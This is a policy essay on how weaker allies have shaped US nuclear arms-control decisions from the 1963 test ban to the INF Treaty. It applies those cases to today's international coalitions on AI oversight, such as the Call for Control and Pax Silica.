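West Germans felt both fears within a decade. In 1977 Chancellor Helmut Schmidt warned about the Soviet SS-20, a missile that could hit most of Western Europe but not the United States. As Geiger explains in *Controversies Over the Double Zero Option*, doubts were growing about whether the United States would use its nuclear weapons to protect Europe. NATO decided in 1979 to station new American missiles in Europe if talks failed. By 1983 more than four million West Germans had signed an appeal against the missiles because they expected their country to become the battlefield.

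These fears can give the weaker side influence, because the protector also has something to lose. Snyder's later book *Alliance politics* (1997) treats dealings between allies as bargaining, much like those between enemies. An ally's leverage depends on how much each side needs the other, how firmly each is committed and how much each cares about the matter in dispute. The United States was far stronger than West Germany but could not convincingly threaten to abandon it to the Soviet Union.

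### How weaker allies influence Washington

Robert Keohane's 1971 article "The Big Influence of Small Allies" describes how small allies influence the United States. A small ally can bargain with the American government as a whole, for instance over the rent for a military base. It can work with one part of that government, such as an armed service that wants the base and will argue the ally's case in Washington. It can also appeal to American voters and interest groups. James, in *Influencing the United States*, updates the list from the junior ally's perspective and adds "bonding", which means building close political and institutional ties.

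Thomas Risse-Kappen's *Cooperation among Democracies* (1995) makes a stronger claim about democracies, arguing that Europeans shaped American decisions on vital security questions even when the United States dominated the alliance. They did so because democratic allies expected timely consultation, leaders could point to pressure from their own voters, and officials in different countries formed coalitions against other officials. Early consultation matters because it lets a government object before Washington has fixed its position.

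Treaty texts give some support to the claim about consultation. Chiba, Johnson and Leeds, in *Careful Commitments*, examined alliances signed between 1815 and 2003 and found that those among democracies more often include a duty to consult. But they attribute this to democratic leaders' caution rather than to junior allies' influence. Breaking promises does these leaders serious harm, so they prefer limited ones, and a promise to consult commits them to less than a promise to fight.

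Bures (1997), in *Cooperation within NATO*, asked whether allies influence American policy more by standing together or by working with supporters inside the American government. He studied British and French challenges to American policy over the Korean War, the Suez crisis and the nuclear test ban. Both approaches helped, but working with supporters inside the government mattered more.

### Britain and the test-ban treaty of 1963

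At first, the United States would stop nuclear tests only as part of a deal that also ended the production of material for bombs. It dropped that condition in 1958 and opened talks in Geneva with Britain and the Soviet Union. Britain had opposed an early ban while it was still developing a hydrogen bomb. Once it had one, and Congress had allowed the United States to share weapon designs with it, Prime Minister Harold Macmillan pressed for a ban on all tests.

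The main obstacle was inspection. Instruments could not always distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. On a trip to Moscow in 1959, Macmillan suggested a fixed number of inspection visits a year. In March 1960 he flew to see President Dwight Eisenhower, who then agreed to a temporary halt to small underground tests despite objections from his defence department and the Atomic Energy Commission.

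Macmillan also controlled territory that Washington wanted. After the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961, President John F. Kennedy asked to use Christmas Island, a British possession in the Pacific, for American atmospheric tests. Macmillan agreed but used the request to press for another attempt to negotiate. In the spring of 1963 he persuaded Kennedy to join him in proposing that senior envoys go to Moscow, and their talks produced a treaty in ten days.

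The treaty bans tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allows them underground, so Britain did not get the complete ban it had wanted. Eisenhower had offered a ban on atmospheric tests alone in April 1959, and the United States and Britain had presented a similar draft in 1962. British pressure probably helped to keep the talks going and to restart them, but Washington had proposed the terms before.

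Britain did obtain a formal veto over later changes to the treaty. Any amendment needs a majority of all parties, "including the votes of all of the Original Parties", which were the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain. France, an ally with its own bomb, refused to sign, and the treaty went ahead without it.

### West Germany, Euratom and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 was meant to stop more states from acquiring nuclear weapons. The 1965 US draft would have allowed a NATO fleet with nuclear missiles and multinational crews, which would have given West Germany a share in the weapons. The Soviet Union would not accept this. By the end of 1966 the Johnson administration had given up the idea, and the two powers agreed on wording that forbids nuclear states from transferring weapons to anyone. In February 1967 the West German chancellor, Kurt Georg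 Kiesinger, complained of "atomic complicity" between the United States and the Soviet Union.

West Germany lost that argument, although the United States assured its allies that NATO's existing arrangements could continue. The allies did better on inspection. American negotiators wanted the International Atomic Energy Agency to inspect civilian nuclear work in every non-nuclear-weapon state that joined the treaty. West Germany, Italy and the Benelux countries already accepted inspections by Euratom, the European Community's nuclear body, and wanted to keep them. They feared that outside inspectors might steal industrial secrets and that their firms would be at a disadvantage against American ones. The Soviet Union objected that Euratom's members would in effect be inspecting themselves.

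The disagreement delayed the text. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts that left the article on inspection blank, and they filled it in the following January. The signed version lets states make agreements with the agency "either individually or together with other States", so the Euratom countries could negotiate as a group. Under the agreement they reached in 1973, the agency checks Euratom's findings but keeps the right to verify them independently. President Lyndon Johnson also offered to open American civilian plants to inspection, which addressed part of the complaint about unfair competition.

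Germans and Italians also objected to the treaty's duration. The first drafts had no time limit, but the signed treaty provided for a conference after 25 years to decide whether to extend it.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is the clearest nuclear case of allies amending an agreement. They had leverage because Soviet leaders wanted above all to keep nuclear weapons out of West German hands, and a treaty that West Germany refused to sign would have been worth much less to the Soviet Union. West Germany waited until November 1969 to sign and until 1975 to ratify.

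### European reactions to Reykjavik

At Reykjavik in October 1986, President Ronald Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev went much further than their allies expected. Reagan proposed eliminating all ballistic missiles within ten years and, according to the American record, said that eliminating all nuclear weapons would be fine with him. The talks broke down over limits on Reagan's missile defence plan.

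Britain had particular reason to object because its future deterrent was Trident, a ballistic missile bought from the United States. Many Europeans also believed that only nuclear weapons made up for the Soviet bloc's larger conventional forces. Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher went to Camp David in November and secured a joint statement of priorities. It listed a treaty on medium-range missiles, a halving of strategic weapons and a ban on chemical weapons. It reaffirmed the sale of Trident and NATO's reliance on nuclear deterrence, but omitted the abolition of ballistic missiles.

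It is uncertain how much of this was Thatcher's doing. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff had warned Reagan in late October that abolition within ten years carried high risks. Reagan still signed an order on 3 November to plan for it, so the military objection alone had not ended the idea. The two powers had also agreed in principle a year earlier to halve strategic weapons. Thatcher's visit gave American opponents of abolition a presidential statement to cite, but Gorbachev's conditions had already prevented a deal, so there was none for her to stop.

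### The zero option and the INF Treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty covered land-based missiles. Its central idea was the "zero option", under which NATO would cancel its new missiles if the Soviet Union scrapped its SS-20s. Schmidt's government lobbied Washington for this in 1981 because Schmidt wanted to calm the protesters at home. According to Geiger, hardliners in the Pentagon backed the same proposal because they expected Moscow to reject it, while supporters of arms control in the State Department were worried for the same reason. Reagan adopted the proposal that November, and Moscow rejected it.

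Schmidt's successor, Helmut Kohl, gained influence by being loyal. He promised Reagan in 1982 to accept the missiles even if every other European government refused. The following June, protesters attacked his motorcade while he was with Vice-President George H. W. Bush, who urged Reagan to "do all we can to ease his way". The United States then offered Moscow several compromises, as Kohl had asked, which helped him argue at home that Washington was negotiating seriously. The Bundestag approved deployment in November 1983, after a 23-hour debate.

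#### Soviet missiles in Asia

Japan feared that a deal covering only Europe would leave it facing the SS-20 missiles in Soviet Asia, or that Moscow would move more of them east. At the G7 summit in Williamsburg in 1983, Prime Minister Yasuhiro Nakasone endorsed a statement that the members' security was indivisible and had to be treated globally. American proposals also covered Asia. Yet at Reykjavik, Reagan accepted terms that would let the Soviet Union keep 100 warheads in Asia, on about 33 missiles, and the United States keep 100 in Alaska.

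Gorbachev gave up the remaining missiles on 21 July 1987, and the treaty signed that December banned them everywhere. Japan got what it had asked for, but the United States had wanted the same thing in 1981 and had been ready to accept less in 1986. A total ban was also easier to verify, and Gorbachev was trying to improve relations with China, which had its own complaints about the missiles. Japan's objection may have helped sustain the demand for a total ban, but it did not prevent the American concession at Reykjavik.

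#### The second zero and the Pershing 1a

In the spring of 1987 Moscow proposed also abolishing missiles with ranges of 500 to 1,000 kilometres. Kohl and his defence minister, Manfred Wörner, wanted equal, lower limits rather than a ban. Wörner feared that a ban would leave NATO mainly with very short-range weapons that could hit only German soil, and would weaken the American commitment to Europe.

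Secretary of State George Shultz told the allies that the alternative to a second zero was to build new missiles in that range. The most likely option was to shorten the range of the Pershing II, which would have kept a hated weapon in West Germany. Bonn had also assured the public for years that the missile could not reach Moscow, and if its range could easily be shortened, that would have suggested it could as easily be lengthened. Shultz therefore made the no-agreement outcome worse for Kohl. Kohl's foreign minister, the opposition and most of the public already favoured the second zero, and Kohl accepted it in June.

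West German Chancellor Helmut Kohl supported a US-Soviet deal on Euromissiles on the condition that West Germany keep its 72 Pershing 1a missiles, according to *Kohl announces Euromissile position* in The Christian Science Monitor. West Germany owned these older missiles, and the United States controlled their warheads. Moscow demanded their removal. Washington and Bonn replied that the superpowers had no authority to bargain over a third country's weapons. That argument would probably become harder to maintain, according to *Pressure rises on W. Germany to negotiate on its own missiles* in the same newspaper.

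On 26 August Kohl offered to scrap the missiles once the superpowers had ratified a treaty and destroyed their own. An American official called the offer "surprising", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bonn Offers to Sweep Away Key Obstacle to Arms Pact*. In a statement kept by the Reagan Library (1987), the White House insisted that the missiles were still a matter for Bonn to decide in consultation with NATO. Kohl had other reasons to give way, including an upcoming visit by the East German leader, Erich Honecker, which needed Soviet consent. The Christian Science Monitor judged that his offer conceded nothing of substance, because Bonn had already declined to modernise the missiles.

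The Los Angeles Times' *Would Remove Warheads on Pershings* (1987) reported that the American government promised to withdraw the warheads once West Germany retired its Pershing missiles, but refused to negotiate on this with Moscow. Moscow accepted this arrangement in September, partly because of Kohl's offer to dismantle the missiles, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bonn to Dismantle Missiles Early*. Kohl therefore gave up the missiles even though the treaty did not cover them. He had a practical veto for a few weeks, but using it would have meant blocking a popular treaty in front of his own voters.

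The treaty also needed allied permission to work. It gave Soviet inspectors the right to visit American missile sites in Belgium, Britain, Italy, the Netherlands and West Germany, so the United States signed a separate agreement with those five governments three days after signing the treaty.

### Whether Washington's own divisions explain the results

A sceptic can argue that allies succeeded only where American officials disagreed among themselves or did not much care.

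| Case | Washington's early position | Allied demand | Result | Opinion in Washington |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test ban, 1963 | Ban only within a wider deal | Britain: ban all tests | Underground tests still allowed | Divided |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty: sharing | Leave room for a NATO nuclear fleet | West Germany: keep that option | Option lost | Divided, then decided |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty: inspection | International inspectors in every non-nuclear state | Keep Euratom's inspections | Joint agreement with Euratom | Flexible about who inspects first |
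| Reykjavik, 1986 | Abolish ballistic missiles | Britain: keep deterrence and Trident | No treaty; abolition dropped | President and military divided |
| INF: Asia | Global ban, then 100 warheads allowed | Japan: global ban | Global ban | Preferred a global ban |
| INF: second zero, 1987 | Accept it | Kohl: lower limits, not zero | Zero | Administration in favour |
| INF: Pershing 1a | Exclude from talks | West Germany: keep them | Excluded, but scrapped | Deferred to Bonn |

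The cases mostly fit the sceptic's reading. The administration knew what it wanted on the second zero, and Kohl failed to change its position. The Suez crisis of 1956 is a stronger example, since Eisenhower forced Britain and France to withdraw from Egypt. Bures found that coalitions mattered more than allied unity, which also supports this reading because a coalition requires somebody in Washington to join it.

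But American officials are rarely unanimous about arms control, so the sceptic's argument can explain almost any allied success. It also doesn't predict which American faction will win. In 1960 Eisenhower's officials had been arguing for months about a halt to small tests when Macmillan came to see him, and he then sided with those who wanted one. The inspection clause is harder for the sceptic to explain. Washington could be flexible about Euratom, but Moscow had objected strongly and still accepted a compromise. An ally with an asset that both powers needed could therefore change the terms for Washington's opponent too.

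### Statistical studies of restraint

Researchers have also tested whether alliances restrain their members, mainly in military crises. In *To Concede or to Resist?*, Fang, Johnson and Leeds (2014) modelled a crisis involving a challenger that makes a demand, a target, and the target's ally, which can recommend a settlement. A target that values the alliance highly may concede because it fears losing the ally's support if it resists. Their statistical analysis of disputes supports this prediction.

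Hwang (2025), in *The restraint effect of alliances on military responses during crises*, examined 792 cases of states in crisis between 1918 and 2016 to see whether each state threatened or used force, or relied on means such as negotiation. Having a defence pact lowered the predicted chance of a military response by about 12 percentage points, and having a major power as the ally lowered it by about 13 more. The figures were about 11 and 21 points in a second model, which allowed for the possibility that states that get into crises differ from those that avoid them.

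The result for major-power allies is fragile. In Hwang's simpler models, it lost statistical significance once he accounted for the defence pact itself. When he split the data by period, it appeared only in the Cold War, from 1946 to 1990. Hwang suggests that weaker states had no alternative protector during that period, and that the effect could return if rivalry between the United States and China divides the world again.

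Both studies mostly concern strong states holding back weak ones. In 2010, for example, the United States talked South Korea out of a massive retaliation after North Korea shelled one of its islands. Evidence of allies restraining the United States is more relevant to a coalition that wants to constrain Washington. Beckley (2015), in *The Myth of Entangling Alliances*, reviewed American military conflicts since 1948. He found only five apparent cases in which alliances drew the United States into a conflict, and at least four in which allies kept it from escalating. His sample included 188 disputes up to 2010, according to a review in H-Diplo/ISSF, so restraint by allies was rare among them. Allies may have restrained the United States more often than his count shows, because Beckley could not count conflicts that never began.

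The United States has also had mixed results when using military and economic aid to restrain its allies, as Priebe, Rooney and colleagues (2021) found in *Do Alliances and Partnerships Entangle the United States in Conflict?* None of these studies measures influence on arms treaties or on AI. They support the claim that allies sometimes change each other's behaviour by applying pressure, and they suggest that the stronger ally succeeds more often.

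### From missiles to AI

The largest difference between nuclear arms and AI is location. NATO's missiles could threaten the Soviet Union only from European soil, so the Bundestag could have stopped part of the planned deployment with a vote. Kennedy likewise wanted a British island for his tests. American companies train most frontier models at home, where allied parliaments cannot refuse them a site. Allies do have influence over chips and chipmaking machines, but refusing to supply them would hurt their own companies, whereas many Europeans would have welcomed the missiles' removal.

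Inspection is closer to the nuclear case. If an AI agreement covered American-owned data centres abroad, Chinese inspectors would need permission from the host governments, as Soviet inspectors did in 1987. Those governments could ask for something in return, such as the test results. Inspectors would not need their permission if the agreement covered only sites in the United States and China.

The duty to consult is also weaker for AI than for nuclear weapons. European and Japanese leaders could claim a say over nuclear weapons because their defence depended on them, and NATO set up a Nuclear Planning Group in 1966 to discuss nuclear policy. An AI safety agreement would not obviously concern the alliance. Article 4 of the NATO treaty lets any member call for consultation when it believes its security is threatened, so a government could raise a US-China deal there, but the article would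 not give it a vote on the deal.

Coalitions between allied and American officials carry over to AI more easily. Britain's AI Security Institute already tests American models alongside American government experts, who could use its findings in their arguments in Washington. Members of Congress who want stricter oversight, such as Senator Josh Hawley, could cite allied support. The nuclear record suggests that allies should look for these partners before the president has chosen a position.

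### Trust in American protection

Allied cohesion also depends on whether governments believe the United States would defend them, and there are strong reasons to think this belief has weakened. In January 2026 Trump threatened eight European NATO members with tariffs because they opposed his attempt to acquire Greenland, a Danish territory, though he dropped the threat within days. Britain and France had already agreed in July 2025 that they could coordinate their nuclear forces, which are independent of American command. In a 2025 survey by the Asan Institute, a research organisation in Seoul, about three-quarters of respondents favoured South Korea having its own nuclear weapons. A majority of South Koreans had held that view for years, so it is not simply a reaction to Trump.

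Washington's conduct on AI has added to the doubt. The export order of June 2026 and the MATCH Act both show that a defence treaty gives an ally little protection in a dispute over technology, though neither shows that the United States would fail to send troops in a war.

Distrust could make allies either more deferential or more willing to disagree. A government that fears abandonment and has no other protector may try harder to please Washington. NATO members promised in June 2025 to raise defence and related spending to 5 per cent of national income by 2035, partly to keep the United States committed and partly because of Russia. Kohl's unconditional promise in 1982 came from a similar wish to be seen as reliable. But a government that expects little help whatever it does risks less by disagreeing. Eleven NATO members signed the Call for Control while American policy opposed new international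 oversight, which fits the second pattern, although they gave up little by signing. Poland and South Korea are more exposed than Spain, so they may find it harder to take the same risks.

### Beijing's ties

China has no comparable group of allies. North Korea, its one treaty ally, has no role in frontier AI. Hwang notes that Beijing condemned North Korea's 2017 nuclear test and imposed further sanctions, so in this alliance too, the stronger state mainly restrains the weaker one. North Korea has also had a mutual-defence treaty with Russia since 2024, which makes it less dependent on China.

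Beijing is unlikely to soon gain allies with more to offer. The Atlantic Council's *Why democracies stick together* (2025) finds that rich democracies seldom ally with nondemocratic powers. Most of the states that control chokepoints in AI are rich democracies.

The Soviet bloc gives mixed evidence on whether a nondemocratic power listens to its allies. After West Germany accepted American missiles in 1983, East Germany had to take new Soviet ones, although its leader disliked having nuclear weapons in Europe, as Wentker recounts in *The German Democratic Republic, Gorbachev, and the INF Treaty*. But in 1961 an earlier East German leader, Walter Ulbricht, had pressed a reluctant Moscow to close the border in Berlin, and he had leverage because his state might otherwise have collapsed.

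China was once the disappointed ally. In July 1963 it had a defence treaty with the Soviet Union and opposed the test ban. A Chinese delegation was in Moscow for talks with Soviet leaders when the American and British envoys arrived to negotiate the ban. The Soviet Union signed the test ban treaty anyway, and China tested its first bomb the following year.

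## What divides the coalitions

Since December 2025, many governments other than the United States and China have joined AI groups with different sponsors and purposes. Several have signed both the Call for Control, which asks for mandatory tests, and American texts that put growth first. They could sign both because none of these texts has yet required much of them. A coalition that tried to constrain the United States or China would require more, and its members would have to decide which commitment they valued most.

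### Who belongs to which group

Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain group, has grown quickly. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline by an American technology think tank, counts seven signatories of the founding declaration in December 2025 and 25 by August 2026. NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential* also lists the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates among the first signatories, but ITIF does not. Both countries are now members. By November 2026, the group included 26 countries and the European Union.

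Governments can also sign texts linked to Pax Silica without joining it, as Bahrain did in June 2026, when 35 countries signed a statement on AI opportunity. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarises the statement as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. Signatories also agreed to explore exporting AI technology together and to widen access to computing power, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026).

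In the San Francisco Declaration of 15 November 2026, the United States and nine partners agreed on which technologies and infrastructure are sensitive and promised to safeguard them together. One aim is to stop unauthorised transfers and misuse (Combs, 2026, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*). The signatories will set up five working groups, on innovation policy, the use of AI in key sectors, supply chains, secure trading hubs, and security (The Tribune, *India, US, 8 other nations sign pact to safeguard AI supply chains*). Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge of Pax Silica, expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign a week later, according to a *Financial Times* report cited by Anews.

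China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed WAICO in July 2025, a year before its launch, and warned that a few countries and companies might otherwise monopolise AI.

The table uses the Finnish president's list of the Call's first signatories, Pax Silica's membership in November 2026, and the State Department's list for the San Francisco Declaration.

| Groups | Governments |
|---|---|
| Call for Control, Pax Silica and San Francisco Declaration | Australia, Singapore, UAE |
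| Call for Control and Pax Silica | Finland, Germany, Kazakhstan, Netherlands, Norway, European Union |
| Call for Control, and observer in Pax Silica | Canada, Estonia |
| Call for Control, outside Pax Silica | Bahrain, Denmark, Iceland, Ireland, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye |
| Pax Silica and San Francisco Declaration, outside the Call at launch | Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, South Korea, United States |
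| Pax Silica, outside the Call at launch | Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, Greece, Italy, Panama, Paraguay, Philippines, Portugal, Sweden |
| WAICO | 29 countries in a group led by China; India has stayed out |

The Call has attracted more interest since its launch. Leaders from 31 countries joined an online meeting about it on 28 October, according to the Norwegian government (cited in CaleaEuropeana.ro, *Dan Neculăescu*, 2026). Romania's foreign minister attended and offered his country's expertise, but also raised disinformation and the military use of AI. New participants may therefore bring new subjects as well as support. Attending a meeting also commits a government to even less than signing the text does.

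### Governments in more than one group

Eight of the Call's 20 founding countries also belong to the American-led Pax Silica. They include Finland and Norway, which had already joined Pax Silica when they launched the Call and proposed international oversight that Washington opposed.

The three countries that have signed all three texts have different reasons to keep on good terms with the United States. Australia is an ally that sells minerals. Singapore has no defence treaty with Washington but depends on trade and hosts many data centres. The UAE has money and energy for data centres but needs American chips for them. The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE and US Deepen AI and Technology Partnership at Pax Silica Summit* presented the June statement as a way to combine innovation with trust.

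Kazakhstan has signed the Call and the Pax Silica Declaration. It borders China and Russia, has a defence treaty with Russia and is the world's largest producer of uranium. A country in that position is better off having several partners than choosing between them.

These memberships could conflict if the Call led to binding rules. Suppose the Call's members agreed not to host any model that had failed an independent test, and an American company wanted to run such a model in Abu Dhabi. The UAE would have to break that agreement or risk losing its supply of chips.

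The absences from the Call matter more than the overlaps. Four places have a chokepoint in AI chip production, and only one of them, the Netherlands, signed at the launch. Japan and South Korea did not, and Taiwan, which most governments do not recognise as a state, is a Pax Silica observer. The governments that ask for limits on AI therefore control few of the inputs they would need to pressure Washington, and most governments that do control them work with Washington in Pax Silica.

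Using a chokepoint against the United States may also become more awkward. One aim of the San Francisco Declaration is to keep sensitive technology from being used for "undue economic leverage", according to Hindustan Times' *San Francisco Declaration*. The signatories were probably thinking of China, but American officials could accuse South Korea of the same thing if it withheld memory chips to win limits on AI.

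Some governments outside the Call still work with its sponsors. On 12 November Britain and Norway agreed to explore closer cooperation between their AI safety bodies on testing and evaluation, and to look for ways to link their diplomatic initiatives, according to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*. Three days later Britain signed the San Francisco Declaration. Together, these steps fit the go-between role Burnham wants for Britain in the G20.

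Brazil, India, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia were also missing from the launch list. All four are G20 members with large populations or large sums to invest in AI, so a coalition without them would have a harder time claiming to represent the countries that use AI.

### Suppliers and buyers

The countries that press hardest for global safeguards mostly consume AI rather than host its leading developers, according to Reporter.gr's *Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου για να μπουν κανόνες*, a Greek account of a *Wall Street Journal* report. Mandatory tests cost these consumer countries little because the developer pays for most of them. If the tests delay a model, the developer's home country also loses tax revenue and perhaps its lead over a rival.

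Countries that sell inputs to AI developers have mixed interests. The Netherlands shares the risk of an AI accident, but its chip-equipment maker, ASML, sells more machines when companies build more chip plants. A limit on the size of new models could reduce those sales.

Canada buys most of its AI from American companies but wants to sell more of its own. When the Norwegian prime minister asked Mark Carney to support the Call, he agreed within ten minutes. That autumn his government announced a $1.6 billion investment in the Canadian developer Cohere, according to Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?*. If Cohere grows, strict rules will cost Canada more. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, already complains that Carney favors voluntary promises over regulators. But Cohere signed the Paris Call, so having a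 domestic developer doesn't necessarily turn a country against oversight.

Some suppliers want global rules too. In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the UN that laboratories in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions about AI alone. Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed an international ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. A developer that would oppose a rule applied only at home may accept the same rule if it also binds competitors. The division between sellers and buyers therefore explains the Trump administration's position better than it explains the positions of some American companies. It also does not explain why India and Brazil, which buy most of their frontier AI, did not sign the Call.

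### Allies and non-aligned states

The Call's founding signatories include twelve American allies and eight countries that have no defence treaty with the United States: Bahrain, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Moldova, Singapore, South Africa and the UAE. South Africa and the UAE also belong to BRICS. This mix makes it harder for Beijing to dismiss the Call as a project of the American alliance.

The signatories' different ties to the United States and China limit what they could do together. American allies already restrict some technology sales to China for military reasons, and might threaten further restrictions unless Beijing accepted tests. South Africa and Kazakhstan have no such restrictions and trade heavily with China. If the signatories pressed Washington instead, the allies would have to consider the effect on their own defence, while South Africa would not. Each group may therefore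 be willing to press the power that the other does not want to offend. Applying the same test to American and Chinese models would be easier for both groups to defend, but it would expose every member to retaliation from both powers.

Allies also disagree with each other about the purpose of cooperation. Japan joined Pax Silica to strengthen supply chains with like-minded countries, according to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs (*Participation of Senior Deputy Minister AKAHORI*, 2026). Reports differ on whether Japan supported the Paris Call in November. Global News names it among the first endorsers, but Al Bayan does not include it in its list of six governments.

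### Limits and access

At the Pax Silica summit in June, Helberg argued that governments should not see AI "primarily through the lens of restriction", according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). The UAE and Bahrain signed the American statement at that time and the Call less than three months later. They could argue that safety testing is compatible with growth, and that might be true of a quick, inexpensive test. The two commitments would be harder to reconcile if a test kept a useful model off the market for six months.

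The Call tries to keep the support of both kinds of government by stating that oversight must not widen the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI. This may have helped attract Kenya and South Africa, although neither government is known to have made it a condition.

A leading power can divide a coalition more easily over access than over safety. Washington can give one country the best chips or models and refuse them to its neighbour, but it cannot easily make an American model safer for Norway than for Denmark. A government that cares mainly about access therefore has more reason to seek a private deal.

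But Pax Silica membership has not guaranteed access. During the June summit, the American order still barred all foreigners from Fable and Mythos. Asked about the order, a State Department representative told The National that American dominance and the protection of critical technologies were compatible. Helberg said Washington was managing releases carefully so that attackers could not use the models against its partners.

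### Industrial interests in the European Union

Eight of the EU's 27 members signed the Call at its launch, as did the Commission's president. France, Italy, Poland and Sweden were among those that did not. France also has not joined Pax Silica, which seven other EU members have joined individually.

National industries help explain these differences. France has Mistral, Europe's best-known developer of general-purpose models. The Netherlands has ASML, Germany has many manufacturers that want to use AI, and Ireland hosts the European headquarters of several American technology companies. In November 2023 the EU's three largest economies, France, Germany and Italy, jointly opposed binding rules for general-purpose models in the AI Act and proposed codes of conduct instead. Mistral and the German developer Aleph Alpha had reason to welcome this proposal, but the final law kept binding duties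 for such models.

Companies can also create interests that cross borders. In 2025 ASML invested €1.3 billion in Mistral and became its largest shareholder. A Dutch company therefore gains if a French developer wins customers from American rivals, and may lose if European rules slow it down.

The EU can overcome some of these differences by voting. Its governments pass laws such as the AI Act by qualified majority, so neither France nor Germany can block one alone. But national governments license the export of chipmaking machines, and EU foreign policy usually needs unanimity. The EU can therefore regulate models sold in Europe more easily than it can threaten to cut off supplies to the United States. In *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026), the European Commission gave opportunities for European business as one of its reasons for joining Pax Silica on behalf of the whole EU.

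### Why members leave even when the coalition helps them

A coalition can break up even if all its members want the same thing. Suppose ten states consider jointly refusing to buy untested AI models. Each state that joins provides one unit of benefit to every one of the ten, including those that stay out, because everyone is safer if developers test their models. But a state gives up three units by joining.

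If all ten states join, each receives 10 in benefits and gives up 3, which leaves 7. A state that leaves still receives 9 from the others' efforts and gives up nothing. It gains 2 by leaving, because it keeps the 3 and loses only the benefit of 1 that it had produced for itself. The gain is the same for any number of members, since with k members each gets k − 3, while one that leaves gets k − 1. So every state has a reason to leave, and if all do, each ends up with 0 instead of 7.

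The result changes if the measure works only when all ten take part. A state that leaves then gets 0 instead of 7, because its departure ends the measure for everyone, so all ten stay. They still have to trust each other at the start, since no state wants to contribute if it expects another to stay out.

When a coalition needs all ten of its members, none is tempted to let the others do the work, but each has a veto. A member could ask the other nine for a reward for staying, and they might agree because each would lose 7 if it left. A leading power could also offer one member a chip deal worth 8, which is more than the 7 it gains by staying. That member would leave, and the coalition would lose its total gains of 70.

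A lower threshold changes both problems. Suppose the measure needs only six of the ten.

| Rule and membership | A member gets | A member that leaves gets | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| No minimum, ten members | 7 | 9 | Members leave until none remain |
| All ten needed, ten members | 7 | 0 | All stay |
| Six needed, ten members | 7 | 9 | Members leave until six remain |
| Six needed, six members | 3 | 0 | The six stay |

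With six members, the four states outside each get 6, twice as much as a member. This may cause resentment, but any of the four can also replace a member that leaves. If a leading power persuades one member to leave, the measure stops and everyone gets 0, so a state outside would gain 3 by joining and restoring it. To stop the measure for good, the leading power would have to keep five of the ten states out, whereas keeping one out is enough when all ten are needed. But it may pay each state less, since membership is worth only 3.

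The economist Scott Barrett found a similar problem with environmental treaties in a 1994 article, *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*. In his model, a treaty that no outside authority can enforce attracts many countries only when they gain little by cooperating.

Members have much less reason to leave if only members get the benefits. In the example, a state that left would then get 0 even if the other nine continued. Pax Silica is more like this, since its Pax Pass project promises quicker processing for members that ship AI goods through Panama. Some Indian commentators saw the group as a "club" whose insiders could enforce chokepoints in the chip supply chain, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). That would help explain why Pax Silica grew so fast, although joining has also required little of members.

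Governments that want limits on AI can copy this only in part. They could share confidential test results or incident reports only with members, but the main benefit, safer models, would also reach countries that contributed nothing.

### Wedge strategies

A leading power may also try to split a coalition. The political scientist Timothy Crawford uses the term wedge strategy for an attempt to prevent, break up or weaken an opposing alliance without giving up more than the divider finds acceptable. His 2011 article *Preventing Enemy Coalitions* argues that such strategies are most likely to have a large effect when the divider makes concessions to one state and stays firm with the others. Threats are riskier because they may drive the targets together.

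Crawford compares two cases from the 1930s. Germany kept the Soviet Union out of a coalition with Britain and France in 1939 by offering it territory in eastern Europe, which the other two would not do. Britain tried to keep Italy away from Germany with concessions, but Italy entered the war on Germany's side in 1940. A government trying to divide a coalition therefore needs to offer its target something the target values more than its partnership with the others. In AI, the United States can offer chips and frontier models that Finland and Norway cannot match.

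An offer should be called a wedge only if there is some evidence that the power making it wanted to weaken a particular coalition, and that the reward depended on the other state leaving or staying out. A generous offer made for commercial reasons can also divide a coalition, but only as a side effect.

### American chips and supply-chain deals

The UAE is the best example of the United States driving a wedge, though the aim was to separate the country from China. The Emirati company G42 had close ties to Chinese technology firms. Under pressure from Washington, it sold its Chinese investments and agreed to remove Chinese equipment, and in April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it. The American government approved sales of advanced Nvidia chips to G42 in November 2025, and in February 2026 G42 proposed a system for meeting Pax Silica's compliance requirements. G42 changed its suppliers,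 and the reward was clearly linked to that change.

The UAE still signed the Call ten months after sales of the same chips were approved. Washington may not have tried to stop it. The Call imposed no obligations and did not threaten American companies, so Washington had little reason to use its influence against it.

Pax Silica as a whole began nine months before the Call, so it is hard to explain as an attempt to split the Call. Its members want to depend less on China for minerals and manufacturing, and American companies want reliable suppliers and customers. The San Francisco Declaration came eight weeks after the Call, so the timing would allow such a motive, but Washington evidently did not require countries to give up the Call. Three of the Declaration's ten signatories had already signed the Call, and Helberg was courting Germany and the Netherlands, which had signed it too.

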